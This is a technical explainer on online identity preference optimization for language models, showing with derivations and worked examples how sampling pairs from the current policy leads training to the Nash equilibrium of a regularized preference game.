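# Online identity preference optimization and the regularized Nash equilibrium

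## What are IPO, the preference game and its regularized Nash equilibrium?

Identity preference optimization (IPO) is a method for training a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which response people preferred. Developers use such methods after a model has learned to predict text, to bring its answers closer to what people want. The original version, offline IPO, uses a fixed set of pairs. Online IPO uses the same loss function but samples new pairs from the model being trained at every step. This change makes the point where training settles the Nash equilibrium of a game. In this game, two players each choose a model, and each tries to produce the preferred response while staying close to the model that training started from. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

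### Policies, preferences and cycles

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. The theory calls this assignment a policy and writes π(y) for the probability of response y. It treats one prompt at a time, so the prompt drops out of the notation. Training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, usually a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers, and a penalty discourages the new policy from straying far from it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far it has strayed:

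KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

The divergence is zero when the two policies are the same, and infinite when π can produce a response that π_ref never does. If π_ref picks each of two responses half the time, a policy that picks one of them 90% of the time has a divergence of about 0.37, and a policy that always picks it has a divergence of log 2, about 0.69. The regularization strength τ is the weight on this penalty.

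The preference function p(y ≻ y') is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y'. It satisfies one rule, p(y ≻ y') + p(y' ≻ y) = 1, so p(y ≻ y) = 1/2. Averaging over responses y' drawn from a policy π gives p(y ≻ π), the win rate of y against π. Averaging over both responses gives p(π ≻ π'), the probability that a response from π is preferred to one from π'.

People can't compare every pair of responses, so in practice a trained network called the preference model estimates p from a prompt and two responses. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) suggests starting from a language model prompted to choose between two answers, then refining it on human comparisons. Reward models, which are more common, instead score one response at a time.

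A score cannot represent cyclic preferences, and cycles arise easily in a group even when each person's preferences are consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people and three responses. The first person ranks them y₃, y₁, y₂, the second y₂, y₃, y₁, and the third y₁, y₂, y₃. Two out of three prefer y₁ to y₂, two out of three prefer y₂ to y₃, and two out of three prefer y₃ to y₁. A reward that agreed with these majorities would have to satisfy r(y₁) > r(y₂) > r(y₃) > r(y₁), which is impossible. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a preference can come from some reward if and only if it is transitive.

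It is less clear how common cycles are. Preference models are themselves language models, so evidence about language models as judges is relevant. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of comparisons between long answers to questions, reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Some of this may be noise. A judge who tossed a fair coin for every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, even though the underlying p would be 1/2 throughout and contain no cycle. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also suggests that noise plays a part, since GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were generally less transitive when the models being compared were close in quality, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was less transitive throughout. But noise may not explain every cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds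 that a single model's apparent cycles can come from a mixture of several coherent rankings, as in the three-person example.

### The Bradley–Terry model and DPO

Most preference training nonetheless assumes a score. The Bradley–Terry model sets

p(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

so that the odds of winning multiply along a chain. If y₁ beats y₂ at two to one and y₂ beats y₃ at two to one, then y₁ must beat y₃ at four to one. In the circle above, y₁ loses to y₃ at one to two.

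Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits such a reward to the comparisons and then trains the policy to maximize the average reward minus τKL(π‖π_ref). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. The best policy for a given reward satisfies r(y) = τ log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] plus a constant, so the policy can stand in for the reward. Write

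h(y, y') = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − log[π(y')/π_ref(y')]

for the amount by which training has shifted the log-odds between two responses. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model cancels the constant and leaves the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), averaged over pairs in which people preferred y⁺ to y⁻:

DPO loss = −log σ(τ h(y⁺, y⁻))

### IPO's aim and its loss

IPO grew out of a concern about preferences that are close to certain. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024; first posted in October 2023) shows that when the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both maximize the average log-odds of beating a response from the data, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a preference probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds about 0.4 to them, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds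 about 2.3. If people always prefer y to y', the reward gap must be infinite, and the best policy never produces y', however large the weight τ on the KL penalty is.

People seldom agree unanimously on which response is better, but a small sample of their preferences often looks unanimous. If 80% of people prefer y, three labels on that pair will all favor y about half the time, and a single label will always look unanimous. When all the labels agree, the DPO loss on the pair keeps falling as h grows and has no minimum at any finite h. According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, RLHF suffers less from this in practice because its reward model underfits. The model never reaches the infinite scores needed to fit the labels exactly, which protects the policy. DPO has no reward model and so lacks this protection, though early stopping can restore some of it.

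IPO replaces the log-odds with the probability itself, which cannot exceed one. (The "identity" in the name is the function that leaves the probability as it is.) Where μ is the data policy, the one that produced the pairs, IPO's aim is to maximize

p(π ≻ μ) − τ KL(π‖π_ref)

over policies π. No reward model appears, and no assumption that preferences are transitive. The loss that pursues this aim on a dataset is a squared error, averaged over the pairs:

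IPO loss = (h(y⁺, y⁻) − 1/(2τ))²

Training therefore pushes the shift in log-odds toward a finite target. The loss penalizes overshooting as much as falling short, and a larger τ brings the target closer to zero, where π and π_ref agree. Minimizing this loss does achieve the stated aim, but this requires proof because the loss involves only single labels and the aim involves average win rates.

An example with two responses shows how IPO differs from DPO. Suppose people always prefer y₁ to y₂, and π_ref and μ choose each response half the time. DPO ends with a policy that always answers y₁, at any τ. IPO ends with π(y₁) = σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.993 at τ = 0.1, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.51 at τ = 10. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also ran both losses on three responses, with one label per pair and all labels consistent with a single ranking. DPO converged on the top response at every τ they tried,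 while IPO stayed near π_ref under strong regularization. These toy problems demonstrate the mechanism, but not how much it matters in a large model.

### The preference game

IPO measures a policy against a fixed opponent, μ. A policy that does well against μ may do badly against other opponents, and often does when preferences are cyclic. For example, if μ mostly answers y₂, the best reply leans toward y₁, which loses to y₃. Munos and colleagues therefore let the opponent choose its policy too. In the plain version of their game, the two players pick policies π and π', and each player's payoff is the probability that its own response is preferred. An equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every opponent. In the three-person circle, that policy picks each response a third of the time.

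They argue for an equilibrium partly because it reflects divided opinion. In their example, a population has three types whose combined preferences form a cycle. The first type's share is 1/3 − ε, for small ε, and the other two split the rest equally. The Nash equilibrium plays y₁ and y₂ with probability 1/3 + ε/2 each, and y₃ with probability 1/3 − ε. A policy that maximizes a fitted Bradley–Terry reward plays only y₁ when ε is slightly positive and only y₂ when it is slightly negative. The example is a fair criticism of pure reward maximization, but it slightly overstates the game's advantage, because with a KL penalty the reward-trained policy also spreads its probability and changes smoothly with the data.

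Munos and colleagues add such a penalty to the game as well, because a preference model is most reliable near the responses it learned from, and because the reference policy may be known to be safe. In the regularized preference game, the player who chooses π against π' receives

G(π, π') = p(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π‖π_ref) + τ KL(π'‖π_ref)

The last term, the opponent's penalty, ensures that the two payoffs always add up to one, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A player can't control this term, so it doesn't affect the best choice of π. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) observe in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that holding the opponent fixed at μ recovers IPO's objective.

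Against a fixed opponent π', the best response multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the win rate, π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ π')/τ), where ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one". The regularized Nash equilibrium π∗ is the policy that is a best response to itself:

π∗(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ π∗)/τ)

Some papers, including *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025), call it a quantal response equilibrium, after an older idea in economics. The policy appears on both sides of the equation, so the equation doesn't provide a way to compute π∗. This difficulty disappears with only two responses, because the win rates of y₁ and y₂ then differ by p(y₁ ≻ y₂) − 1/2 whatever the opponent does. The equilibrium is then the policy that IPO finds on fixed data. The two policies can differ only when there are at least three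 responses.

### Why there is only one equilibrium

An equilibrium exists because the payoff is concave in a player's own policy and convex in the opponent's, the setting of the classical minimax theorem. The KL terms make both curvatures strict, and this is the reason that *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) and *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) give for uniqueness. The proof by Munos and colleagues rests on a cancellation that is worth seeing. Suppose the players' policies at an equilibrium are π₁ and π₂. Each is the best response to the other, so taking logarithms and subtracting gives

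log π₁(y) − log π₂(y) = [p(y ≻ π₂) − p(y ≻ π₁)]/τ + constant

Multiply both sides by π₁(y) − π₂(y) and sum over all responses. The left side becomes KL(π₁‖π₂) + KL(π₂‖π₁). On the right the constant disappears, and 1/τ multiplies

p(π₁ ≻ π₂) + p(π₂ ≻ π₁) − p(π₁ ≻ π₁) − p(π₂ ≻ π₂) = 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0

The two divergences sum to zero and neither can be negative, so both are zero and the players use the same policy. To see that this shared policy is unique, suppose π₁ and π₂ are two candidates for it, each a best response to itself. The right side changes sign but is still zero, so π₁ and π₂ are the same. The argument does not require transitive preferences, but it does require τ > 0. Without the penalty, every policy would be an equilibrium if people were indifferent among all responses.

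### What the equilibrium guarantees

When both players use π∗, each receives exactly 1/2. An opponent who switches to some other policy π cannot gain by it, and since the payoffs sum to one, the player who stays at π∗ cannot lose by it: G(π∗, π) ≥ 1/2. Writing out G and moving the penalties to the other side gives

p(π∗ ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 + τ KL(π∗‖π_ref) − τ KL(π‖π_ref)

π∗ wins more than half the time against the reference policy π_ref, unless the two are identical. It also wins at least half the time against any policy no farther from π_ref than π∗ is. Against a policy farther from π_ref, its guaranteed win rate is below one half, so it may lose more often than it wins. Zhou and colleagues state the familiar guarantee, a win rate of at least 50% against any other policy, for the game without the penalty (τ = 0), which is the only case where it holds in general.

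In the two-response example with τ = 0.5, π∗ answers y₁ 73% of the time. Its win rate against an opponent who always answers y₁ is 0.37, while the inequality gives a lower bound of only 0.21. At τ = 0.1, the win rate is 0.497 and the lower bound is 0.496. The difference is exactly τKL(π‖π∗), where π is the opponent's policy, so adding this term to the right side turns the inequality into an equation.

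For a language model, the guarantee at small τ is weaker than these figures suggest, because policies that produce long responses can be far from π_ref. Consider a policy that always gives one particular answer of a hundred tokens (the word fragments that models produce), each with probability 1/2 under π_ref. Its divergence from π_ref is about 69, so even at τ = 0.1 its penalty is 6.9, and the floor on the win rate against it falls well below zero. The guarantee is therefore informative mainly for policies close to π_ref.

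Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO as supervised learning on a fixed set of pairs, without an adaptive opponent or the aim of finding an equilibrium. But if the pairs come from the current policy instead of μ, training with the same squared loss leads to the equilibrium of this game.

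## What does the squared loss learn from a fixed set of pairs?

Offline IPO learns to score each response by its average win rate against the policy that produced the data. This follows from a short least-squares calculation, which also shows when the choice of data changes the result.

### From single labels to preference margins

Take one pair of responses, y and y', and let h be the shift in log-odds between them, h(y, y'). A person who prefers y adds (h − 1/(2τ))² to the loss. A person who prefers y' adds (−h − 1/(2τ))², which equals (h + 1/(2τ))². The labels pull h toward two opposite targets. If a share p of people prefers y, the average is

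average loss on the pair = (h − (p − 1/2)/τ)² + p(1 − p)/τ²

The last term measures disagreement among the labelers, and training can't change it. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, write out the same step for labels coded as 0 and 1. IPO therefore fits h by regression to the preference margin, p − 1/2, divided by τ. At τ = 0.1, the two targets are 5 and −5. If 80% of people prefer y, the best value of h is 3. If opinion is evenly split, the best value is zero and the odds stay the same as under π_ref.

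*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes IPO differently, as setting the same target for every pair, and infers that this amplifies the signal from pairs of nearly equal quality. That description is accurate for a pair that has a single label and shares no response with another pair. When a pair has many labels, disagreement among them shrinks the target. Even with one label per pair, targets can conflict when pairs share responses. Suppose one person prefers A to B, another B to C and a third A to C. At τ = 0.1 each label sets a target of 5, but the shift from C to A must equal the shift from C to B plus the shift from B to A, so meeting the targets for the two smaller steps would make it 10. The best fit is 3.3 for each smaller step and 6.7 from C to A.

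### Fitting scores to margins

The shifts add up in this way because each is a difference of two scores, h(y, y') = s(y) − s(y'), where s(y) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. Preference margins don't have to add up. In the earlier Bradley–Terry chain, odds of two to one, two to one and four to one give margins of 0.167, 0.167 and 0.300, but the first two sum to 0.333. The mismatch is larger in a cycle. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) studies this problem for rankings in general, splitting a table of margins into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic remainder that no scores can fit.

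When no exact fit exists, the best fit depends on how much each pair counts, and in IPO a pair counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the data. If both responses come independently from the data policy μ, the loss is, up to a constant,

Σ_{y,y'} μ(y) μ(y') [s(y) − s(y') − (p(y ≻ y') − 1/2)/τ]²

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to every score is zero. For the score of y, dividing out 4μ(y) leaves

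Σ_{y'} μ(y') [s(y) − s(y') − (p(y ≻ y') − 1/2)/τ] = 0

In words, the errors on pairs that contain y average to zero over rivals drawn from μ. The average of s(y') is the same number whichever y we started with, and the average of p(y ≻ y') is the win rate p(y ≻ μ). So s(y) equals p(y ≻ μ)/τ plus a constant, and

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ μ)/τ)

This is the best response to a fixed opponent in the regularized preference game, with the data policy μ as the opponent.

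Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, derive the formula from the same equations. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues worked in the other direction. They started from the policy that maximizes IPO's objective, for which h(y, y') must equal [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y' ≻ μ)]/τ, and took the squared error in that equation as the loss. They then proved that replacing the difference in win rates with a single label changes the loss only by a constant. The average label on a pair depends only on p(y ≻ y'), which generally differs from what the win rates imply, but the errors cancel because h is a difference of scores and both responses come from the same policy.

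### What the formula assumes

The cancellation fails if the pairs aren't two independent draws from one policy. Suppose a dataset has four responses in order, each of which beats the next 95% of the time, and compares only neighbors. The three comparisons form no cycle, so the fit is exact, and the shift between the first response and the last is 3 × 0.45/τ, or 1.35/τ. No opponent could produce this policy, because win rates against any opponent differ by at most 1. For unbalanced comparisons, *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) gives a system of linear equations based on how often each pair occurs. A developer who pairs the best and worst of several samples, or the outputs of two different models, is solving a problem of this kind.

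The formula also needs μ to give every response some probability. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses, of which μ produces only the first two. The loss then fixes the ratio of π(y₁) to π(y₂) but leaves π(y₃) free. If 60% of people prefer y₁ to y₂, τ = 0.1 and π_ref is uniform, the policies (0.73, 0.27, 0) and (0.07, 0.03, 0.90) both minimize the loss. IPO's objective still has a single best policy, but the pairs contain too little information to identify it. Any real dataset leaves out nearly all possible responses, and Calandriello and colleagues warn that a policy trained offline can have a low loss and still choose bad responses outside the data.

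Finally, the derivation assumes that each score can change independently. In a neural network, training on one pair also changes the probabilities of similar responses. Holliday and colleagues deliberately left this effect out of their theory, then fine-tuned language models on human rankings of four candidate answers to a prompt. The trained models closely matched the corresponding formula for DPO. This result is encouraging for formulas of this type, but IPO has a different loss, and choosing among four known answers is far easier than open-ended generation.

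Where the formula holds, training can change the odds between two responses by at most a factor of e^(1/τ), because win rates lie between 0 and 1. This factor is about 2.7 at τ = 1 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. The probabilities a language model assigns to two whole answers often differ by more than even the larger factor. In one case that Holliday and colleagues took from CoVal, an OpenAI dataset of human rankings, Qwen2.5-7B gave one of the four answers a probability of 0.956 and another about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Reversing that order would take a shift of 22.5 in log-odds. IPO could not do this with τ above 0.044, even if everyone preferred the unlikely answer.

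### Two responses and three

With only two responses, the opponent makes no difference. One score difference can match one margin exactly, so the log-odds shift by (p − 1/2)/τ however often μ samples each response. The same holds for three or more responses if their margins are additive, meaning that the margin of a over c equals the margin of a over b plus the margin of b over c.

An invented example shows how large the effect of sampling can be. The results below follow from the formula and don't come from an experiment. People prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and A to C with probability 0.6, and they prefer B to C with probability 0.95. C might be a copy of B with an obvious mistake in it, so that almost everyone prefers B to C, while the choice between A and either of them is a matter of taste. The reference policy is uniform, τ is 0.1, and the data policy picks A, B and C with probabilities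 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The win rates against μ are

- A: 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.59
- B: 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.85
- C: 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.445

Dividing by τ, exponentiating and rescaling gives a policy of about (0.07, 0.92, 0.02). A would win a vote against either rival, and offline IPO almost never produces it. The regression shows where the fit went wrong:

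| Pair | Share of pairs with two different responses | Target for h | Fitted h |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 6% | 1.0 | −2.6 |
| A against C | 47% | 1.0 | 1.45 |
| B against C | 47% | 4.5 | 4.05 |

The three targets are incompatible, and the fit puts most of the error on the pair that rarely appears in the data. People prefer A to B, but training multiplies the odds of B over A by more than 13.

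More labels of the same kind would not help, since the calculation already uses exact probabilities, but a different data policy μ could. With a uniform π_ref, A comes first at any τ whenever μ picks C less than 2/9 of the time. For example, a data policy of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) gives about (0.55, 0.32, 0.13). Uniform sampling still puts B first, giving about (0.37, 0.60, 0.03).

In voting theory, a response that beats every rival is a Condorcet winner, and the one with the highest average win rate over its rivals is a Borda winner. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) notes that the two can differ when the Condorcet winner wins all its contests narrowly and the Borda winner loses one narrowly but wins the others by a lot. Holliday and colleagues prove that offline IPO with uniform sampling is a form of Borda voting. Each voter's ranking gives a response one point for every rival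 below it, and training multiplies the response's reference probability by an exponential of its points.

It isn't obvious that the Condorcet winner should always come first. In the example, 40% of people prefer B to A, and B is a much safer choice against C. A fixed opponent also guarantees that a voter who moves a response up their ranking can't lower its probability under offline IPO, because its win rate against μ can't fall. The Nash equilibrium lacks this guarantee because the opponent changes too. Holliday and colleagues prove that for any τ below 1/8, the response's probability can go down. In one CoVal case, with τ = 0.01, a voter who moved an answer up reduced its equilibrium probability from 0.59 to 0.45. Such reversals seem uncommon. Among the cases where one voter could change a probability by at least 0.01, about 5% contained a reversal at τ = 0.01, and none did at τ = 0.1.

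The more awkward feature of offline IPO is that the policy it learns depends on which responses were in the dataset. B gets 92% here, but the same people's preferences would have produced a policy that favors A if the data had been different.

### Which sampling ranks responses correctly?

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO on four responses, and at τ = 0.1 it favored the one that beat each of the others 75% of the time. But Chen and colleagues prove that for any fixed data policy that covers all responses, there are preferences with a Condorcet winner that IPO fails to rank first. (They assume a uniform π_ref. With any other, the results concern how much training raises each response's probability, not its final probability.) Their proof uses three responses in the same pattern as the example above. With uniform sampling, IPO fails when the winner beats both rivals 58% of the time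 and the second response beats the third 92% of the time.

A data policy chosen to suit the preferences can do better. Whenever there is a Condorcet winner, some data policy makes IPO rank it first. In the proof, the data policy almost always produces the winner. The winner is then mostly compared with itself, so its win rate is about one half, while every other response has a win rate below one half. If there is no single winner, the theorem applies to the smallest group of responses whose members all beat everything outside it. Some data policy makes IPO give every member of that group a higher probability than any response outside it.

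Using this directly would require knowing the winner before collecting the data. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the preferences first, but don't specify a method. They also argue that suitable data policies are realistic, since people and well-trained models tend to produce better responses more often. That is a reason to expect samples from a good model to help, but how strongly the sampling must favor the winner depends on the preferences.

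Ranking every response correctly is harder than ranking the best one first. Chen and colleagues construct transitive preferences for which the choice of data policy can put the best response in any position except last. They also prove that for some transitive preferences no data policy yields the correct order. In a constructed example with four responses, the first beats the others with probabilities 5/8, 3/4 and 5/8, the second beats the third and fourth with probabilities 7/8 and 3/4, and the third beats the fourth with probability 9/16. To rank the first above the second, the first two responses must make up at least half of the data. To rank the third above the fourth, the last two must make up at least two-thirds. No data policy can meet both conditions, because the two shares add up to more than 1.

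IPO never reverses the order of two responses if preferences are strongly transitive, whatever the data policy. Strong transitivity requires that when y₁ ranks above y₂ and y₂ above y₃, people prefer y₁ to y₃ at least as strongly as they prefer either y₁ to y₂ or y₂ to y₃. The example with A, B and C violates this condition, because A beats C only 60% of the time although B beats C 95% of the time. When the condition holds, a higher-ranked response does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every rival, and therefore also on average. Bradley–Terry preferences are strongly transitive, so if a reward explains people's choices, sampling can at worst change how far the probabilities move.

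That change can still be large. Chen and colleagues show that, under a further condition on the preferences, sampling more of the higher-ranked responses widens the gaps between them. The condition holds, for instance, when there are a few good, reasonably distinct responses and a long tail of poor ones. Suppose y₁ beats y₂ at two to one, and they beat a poor response at 200 to one and 100 to one respectively. If nearly all the data consist of the poor response, the win rates of y₁ and y₂ are 0.995 and 0.990, and at τ = 0.1 training changes the odds between them by only 5%. If the data come from y₁ and y₂, the odds change by a factor of more than five. Chen and colleagues see both a benefit and a drawback in this, because the policy that separates good responses more sharply also gives less varied answers. But a fixed dataset from a weak model does little to separate good answers from better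 ones, no matter how many labels it contains.

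## Why does sampling from the current policy lead to the Nash equilibrium?

Offline IPO finds the best response to whichever policy produced its data. Calandriello and colleagues instead have the model produce its own training pairs, which makes the model its own opponent. Training can then only converge to a policy that is a best response to itself, which makes that policy the Nash equilibrium of the regularized preference game. They also prove that each training step points, on average, in the same direction as a step of self-play in that game.

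### The online loss

At each step of online IPO, the current policy π produces two independent responses to a prompt. A preference model estimates the probability that people would prefer the first one, the training step adjusts the policy slightly, and the next step uses fresh responses from the adjusted policy. Apart from the source of the pairs, the loss is the same as before:

online IPO loss = E_{y,y' ∼ sg[π]} (h(y⁺, y⁻) − 1/(2τ))²

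Here E means an average, and y⁺ is again the preferred response.

Here sg stands for stop-gradient. The policy affects this loss through both the shift in log-odds, h, and the choice of which pairs are sampled. The stop-gradient excludes the second effect from the gradient used in training, which measures how the loss changes with the model's parameters. The sampling distribution still changes between steps, but it is held constant within each step, as μ was in the offline loss.

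### Where training comes to rest

At any given moment, then, the online gradient equals the gradient of an offline loss whose data policy μ happens to be the current π. The offline loss is a sum of squares in the scores s(y), so its gradient is zero only at its minimum, π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ μ)/τ). Online training is at rest only when the current policy already is the minimum for its own data. Replacing μ with π gives

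π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ π)/τ)

which is the condition for the regularized Nash equilibrium. Since the game has exactly one equilibrium, online IPO has exactly one resting point.

In theory, online sampling meets both assumptions behind the offline formula. The two responses are drawn independently from the same policy, and a language model gives every response some probability, although a response with a probability of one in a billion will practically never be sampled. A policy that always gave the same response would violate the second assumption. Every pair would be two copies of that response, so h would always be zero and the gradient would vanish even though the policy would not be an equilibrium.

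### The three-response example again

In the earlier example, people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 95% of the time, with a uniform π_ref and τ = 0.1. The regularized Nash equilibrium gives A, B and C probabilities of about (0.636, 0.305, 0.059). To check this, first compute the win rates against that policy:

- A: 0.636 × 0.5 + 0.305 × 0.6 + 0.059 × 0.6 = 0.536
- B: 0.636 × 0.4 + 0.305 × 0.5 + 0.059 × 0.95 = 0.463
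- C: 0.636 × 0.4 + 0.305 × 0.05 + 0.059 × 0.5 = 0.299

Dividing by τ and exponentiating gives numbers in the ratio 213.6 to 102.5 to 19.9, and rescaling them to sum to one returns (0.636, 0.305, 0.059).

Offline IPO put B first both when C made up 80% of the data (0.07, 0.92, 0.02) and when the data was uniform (0.37, 0.60, 0.03), because B almost always beats C. The equilibrium policy produces C only about 6% of the time, so those wins add little to B's average, and B's narrow loss to A matters more. The calculation no longer uses an outside dataset, so two developers with the same preferences, π_ref and τ would arrive at the same equilibrium whatever pairs they had collected before.

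But the equilibrium doesn't always favor the response that beats every other. A strong penalty keeps the policy near π_ref, which produces C a third of the time in this example, so B benefits from beating C. The equilibrium also puts B first when τ is above about 0.49. It therefore still depends on π_ref, even though online sampling removes the dependence on μ.

### Each step is a step of self-play

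Self-play updates a policy by gradient ascent on its payoff G(π, π') against a frozen copy of itself. The copy has to be frozen because two identical players always receive 1/2 each, so the payoff would be constant and its gradient zero. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the expected update of online IPO has the same direction as the self-play update.

First, average the loss over the labels. As in the offline case, this turns the loss on a pair into e(y, y')² plus a constant, where

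e(y, y') = h(y, y') − (p(y ≻ y') − 1/2)/τ

is the error on the pair. The constant depends on the sampling distribution and the preferences, both of which are fixed during the step.

Second, differentiate with respect to the model's parameters, writing ∇ for the gradient. The reference policy doesn't change, so the gradient of h(y, y') is ∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y'), and the gradient of the loss is

2 Σ_{y,y'} π(y) π(y') e(y, y') [∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y')]

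Third, swap the names of y and y' in the part that contains ∇log π(y'). Because p(y ≻ y') = 1 − p(y' ≻ y), the preference margin changes sign under the swap, and so does h. The error therefore changes sign too, which makes the two parts equal. Their sum is

4 Σ_{y,y'} π(y) π(y') e(y, y') ∇log π(y)

Fourth, average over y'. The preference p(y ≻ y') becomes the win rate p(y ≻ π), and the average error is

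log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − p(y ≻ π)/τ + c

where c is the same number for every response y.

Finally, c drops out. It multiplies Σ_y π(y) ∇log π(y), which equals Σ_y ∇π(y), and since the probabilities always sum to one, their gradients sum to zero. What remains is

gradient of the online IPO loss = −(4/τ) Σ_y π(y) [p(y ≻ π) − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] ∇log π(y)

The sum on the right is the gradient of the payoff in self-play. The first term in the brackets comes from the win rate and the second from the player's own KL penalty. Differentiating that penalty also produces another multiple of Σ_y π(y) ∇log π(y), which is zero. The opponent's penalty is a constant because the opponent is frozen. A gradient descent step on the IPO loss therefore moves the policy in a direction that increases the payoff.

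The quantity in brackets can be read as a net payoff, which is the win rate of a response minus a penalty for having raised its probability. Training raises the probability of responses whose net payoff is above the policy's average. Suppose online training starts from the offline policy (0.07, 0.92, 0.02). The net payoffs of A, B and C are 0.75, 0.40 and 0.38, and their average under the policy is 0.42, so the probability of A rises. At the equilibrium, all three net payoffs equal 0.472, so no change to the policy can improve on it.

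The word "identical" in the proposition applies to the direction of the two updates but not to their length. For the loss as written above, the IPO gradient is 4/τ times as long. A more general formula in the same paper has 2/τ, because its proof includes only the cases where the first response drawn wins and omits the equal contribution from the cases where the second wins.

The factor of 4/τ changes the effective learning rate, the number that multiplies the gradient at each step. Plain gradient descent on the IPO loss with learning rate η is equivalent to self-play with learning rate 4η/τ, which is 40η at τ = 0.1 and 0.4η at τ = 10. A developer who changes τ but not η therefore also changes the speed of training, and could mistake an effect of speed for an effect of regularization. In their code, Calandriello and colleagues used a simplified loss that equals this one times τ, apart from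 a constant, so the factor there is 4 at any τ. Their optimizer, AdaFactor, also rescales gradients according to their recent size, which cancels most of the effect of multiplying the gradient by a constant.

### A resting point but not a minimum

Calandriello and colleagues call the equilibrium the "minimiser" of the online objective. This is true only if the sampling distribution stays fixed at the equilibrium while the policy varies. Someone who searched over all policies for the lowest loss, with each policy generating its own pairs, would find a different policy.

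The earlier two-response example, in which people always prefer y₁ to y₂ and π_ref is uniform, shows how far the policy with the lowest average loss can be from the equilibrium. At τ = 0.1, the equilibrium produces y₁ 99.3% of the time. Nearly every pair then consists of two copies of y₁, for which h is zero and the loss is 5² = 25, so the average loss is 24.7. A policy that produces y₁ only 80% of the time has an average loss of 21.2, which is about as low as the loss can go. Almost a third of its pairs contain two different responses, and the loss on those pairs is only about 13. Producing y₂ more often lowers the average loss because the preference between y₁ and y₂ is easier to fit than the random preference between two copies.

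Without the stop-gradient, training would move toward that second policy. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, a 2025 paper on training with rewards, splits the full gradient of an on-policy loss into two parts. The first comes from the change in the loss on given samples, and the second from the change in which samples appear. A stop-gradient keeps only the first. In that paper's setting, training leads to the same optimal policy with or without the stop-gradient. The loss there measures how much a regularized reward varies across responses. At the optimum the reward doesn't vary, so the loss is zero and no change in sampling could lower it. The online IPO loss never reaches zero for a policy that sometimes samples the same response twice, so the second part of the gradient can distort the result.

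The online IPO loss is therefore a poor guide to progress. In the two-response case, it falls only from 25 at π_ref to 24.7 at the equilibrium, while the probability of the better answer rises from 50% to 99.3%. A rising loss doesn't prove failure either, because the loss increases as the policy moves from a probability of 80% toward the equilibrium.

Zhou and colleagues analyze a version of online IPO in which the equilibrium is a true minimum. They draw the pairs uniformly from all possible responses and replace the label with a target for h of [p(y ≻ π) − p(y' ≻ π)]/τ, which is the difference between the two responses' win rates against the current policy, divided by τ. The equilibrium meets all these targets exactly, so the loss there is zero. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* explains the difference by separating the role of the pair distribution, which determines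 how much each error counts, from that of the opponent, which determines the target. A developer can choose the pairs freely without moving the equilibrium when the targets are explicit win rates. But if the target is a label on the pair itself, the two responses also serve as each other's opponents, so both must come from π.

That paper calls the version with uniformly sampled pairs "online IPO" and attributes it to Calandriello and colleagues, but their loss samples both responses from the current policy. Results for one version may not hold for the other. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that uniform sampling is also infeasible for a language model, because the responses are whole sentences and nearly all random strings of words are nonsense.

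### From the proof to a neural network

The proof about self-play holds for any model whose probabilities change smoothly with its parameters, including a neural network, because it never adjusts the responses one at a time. The proof about the resting point requires a policy that can adjust each response's probability separately. In a neural network, a zero gradient means only that no small change to the parameters would improve the policy to first order, and the net payoffs of the responses may still differ.

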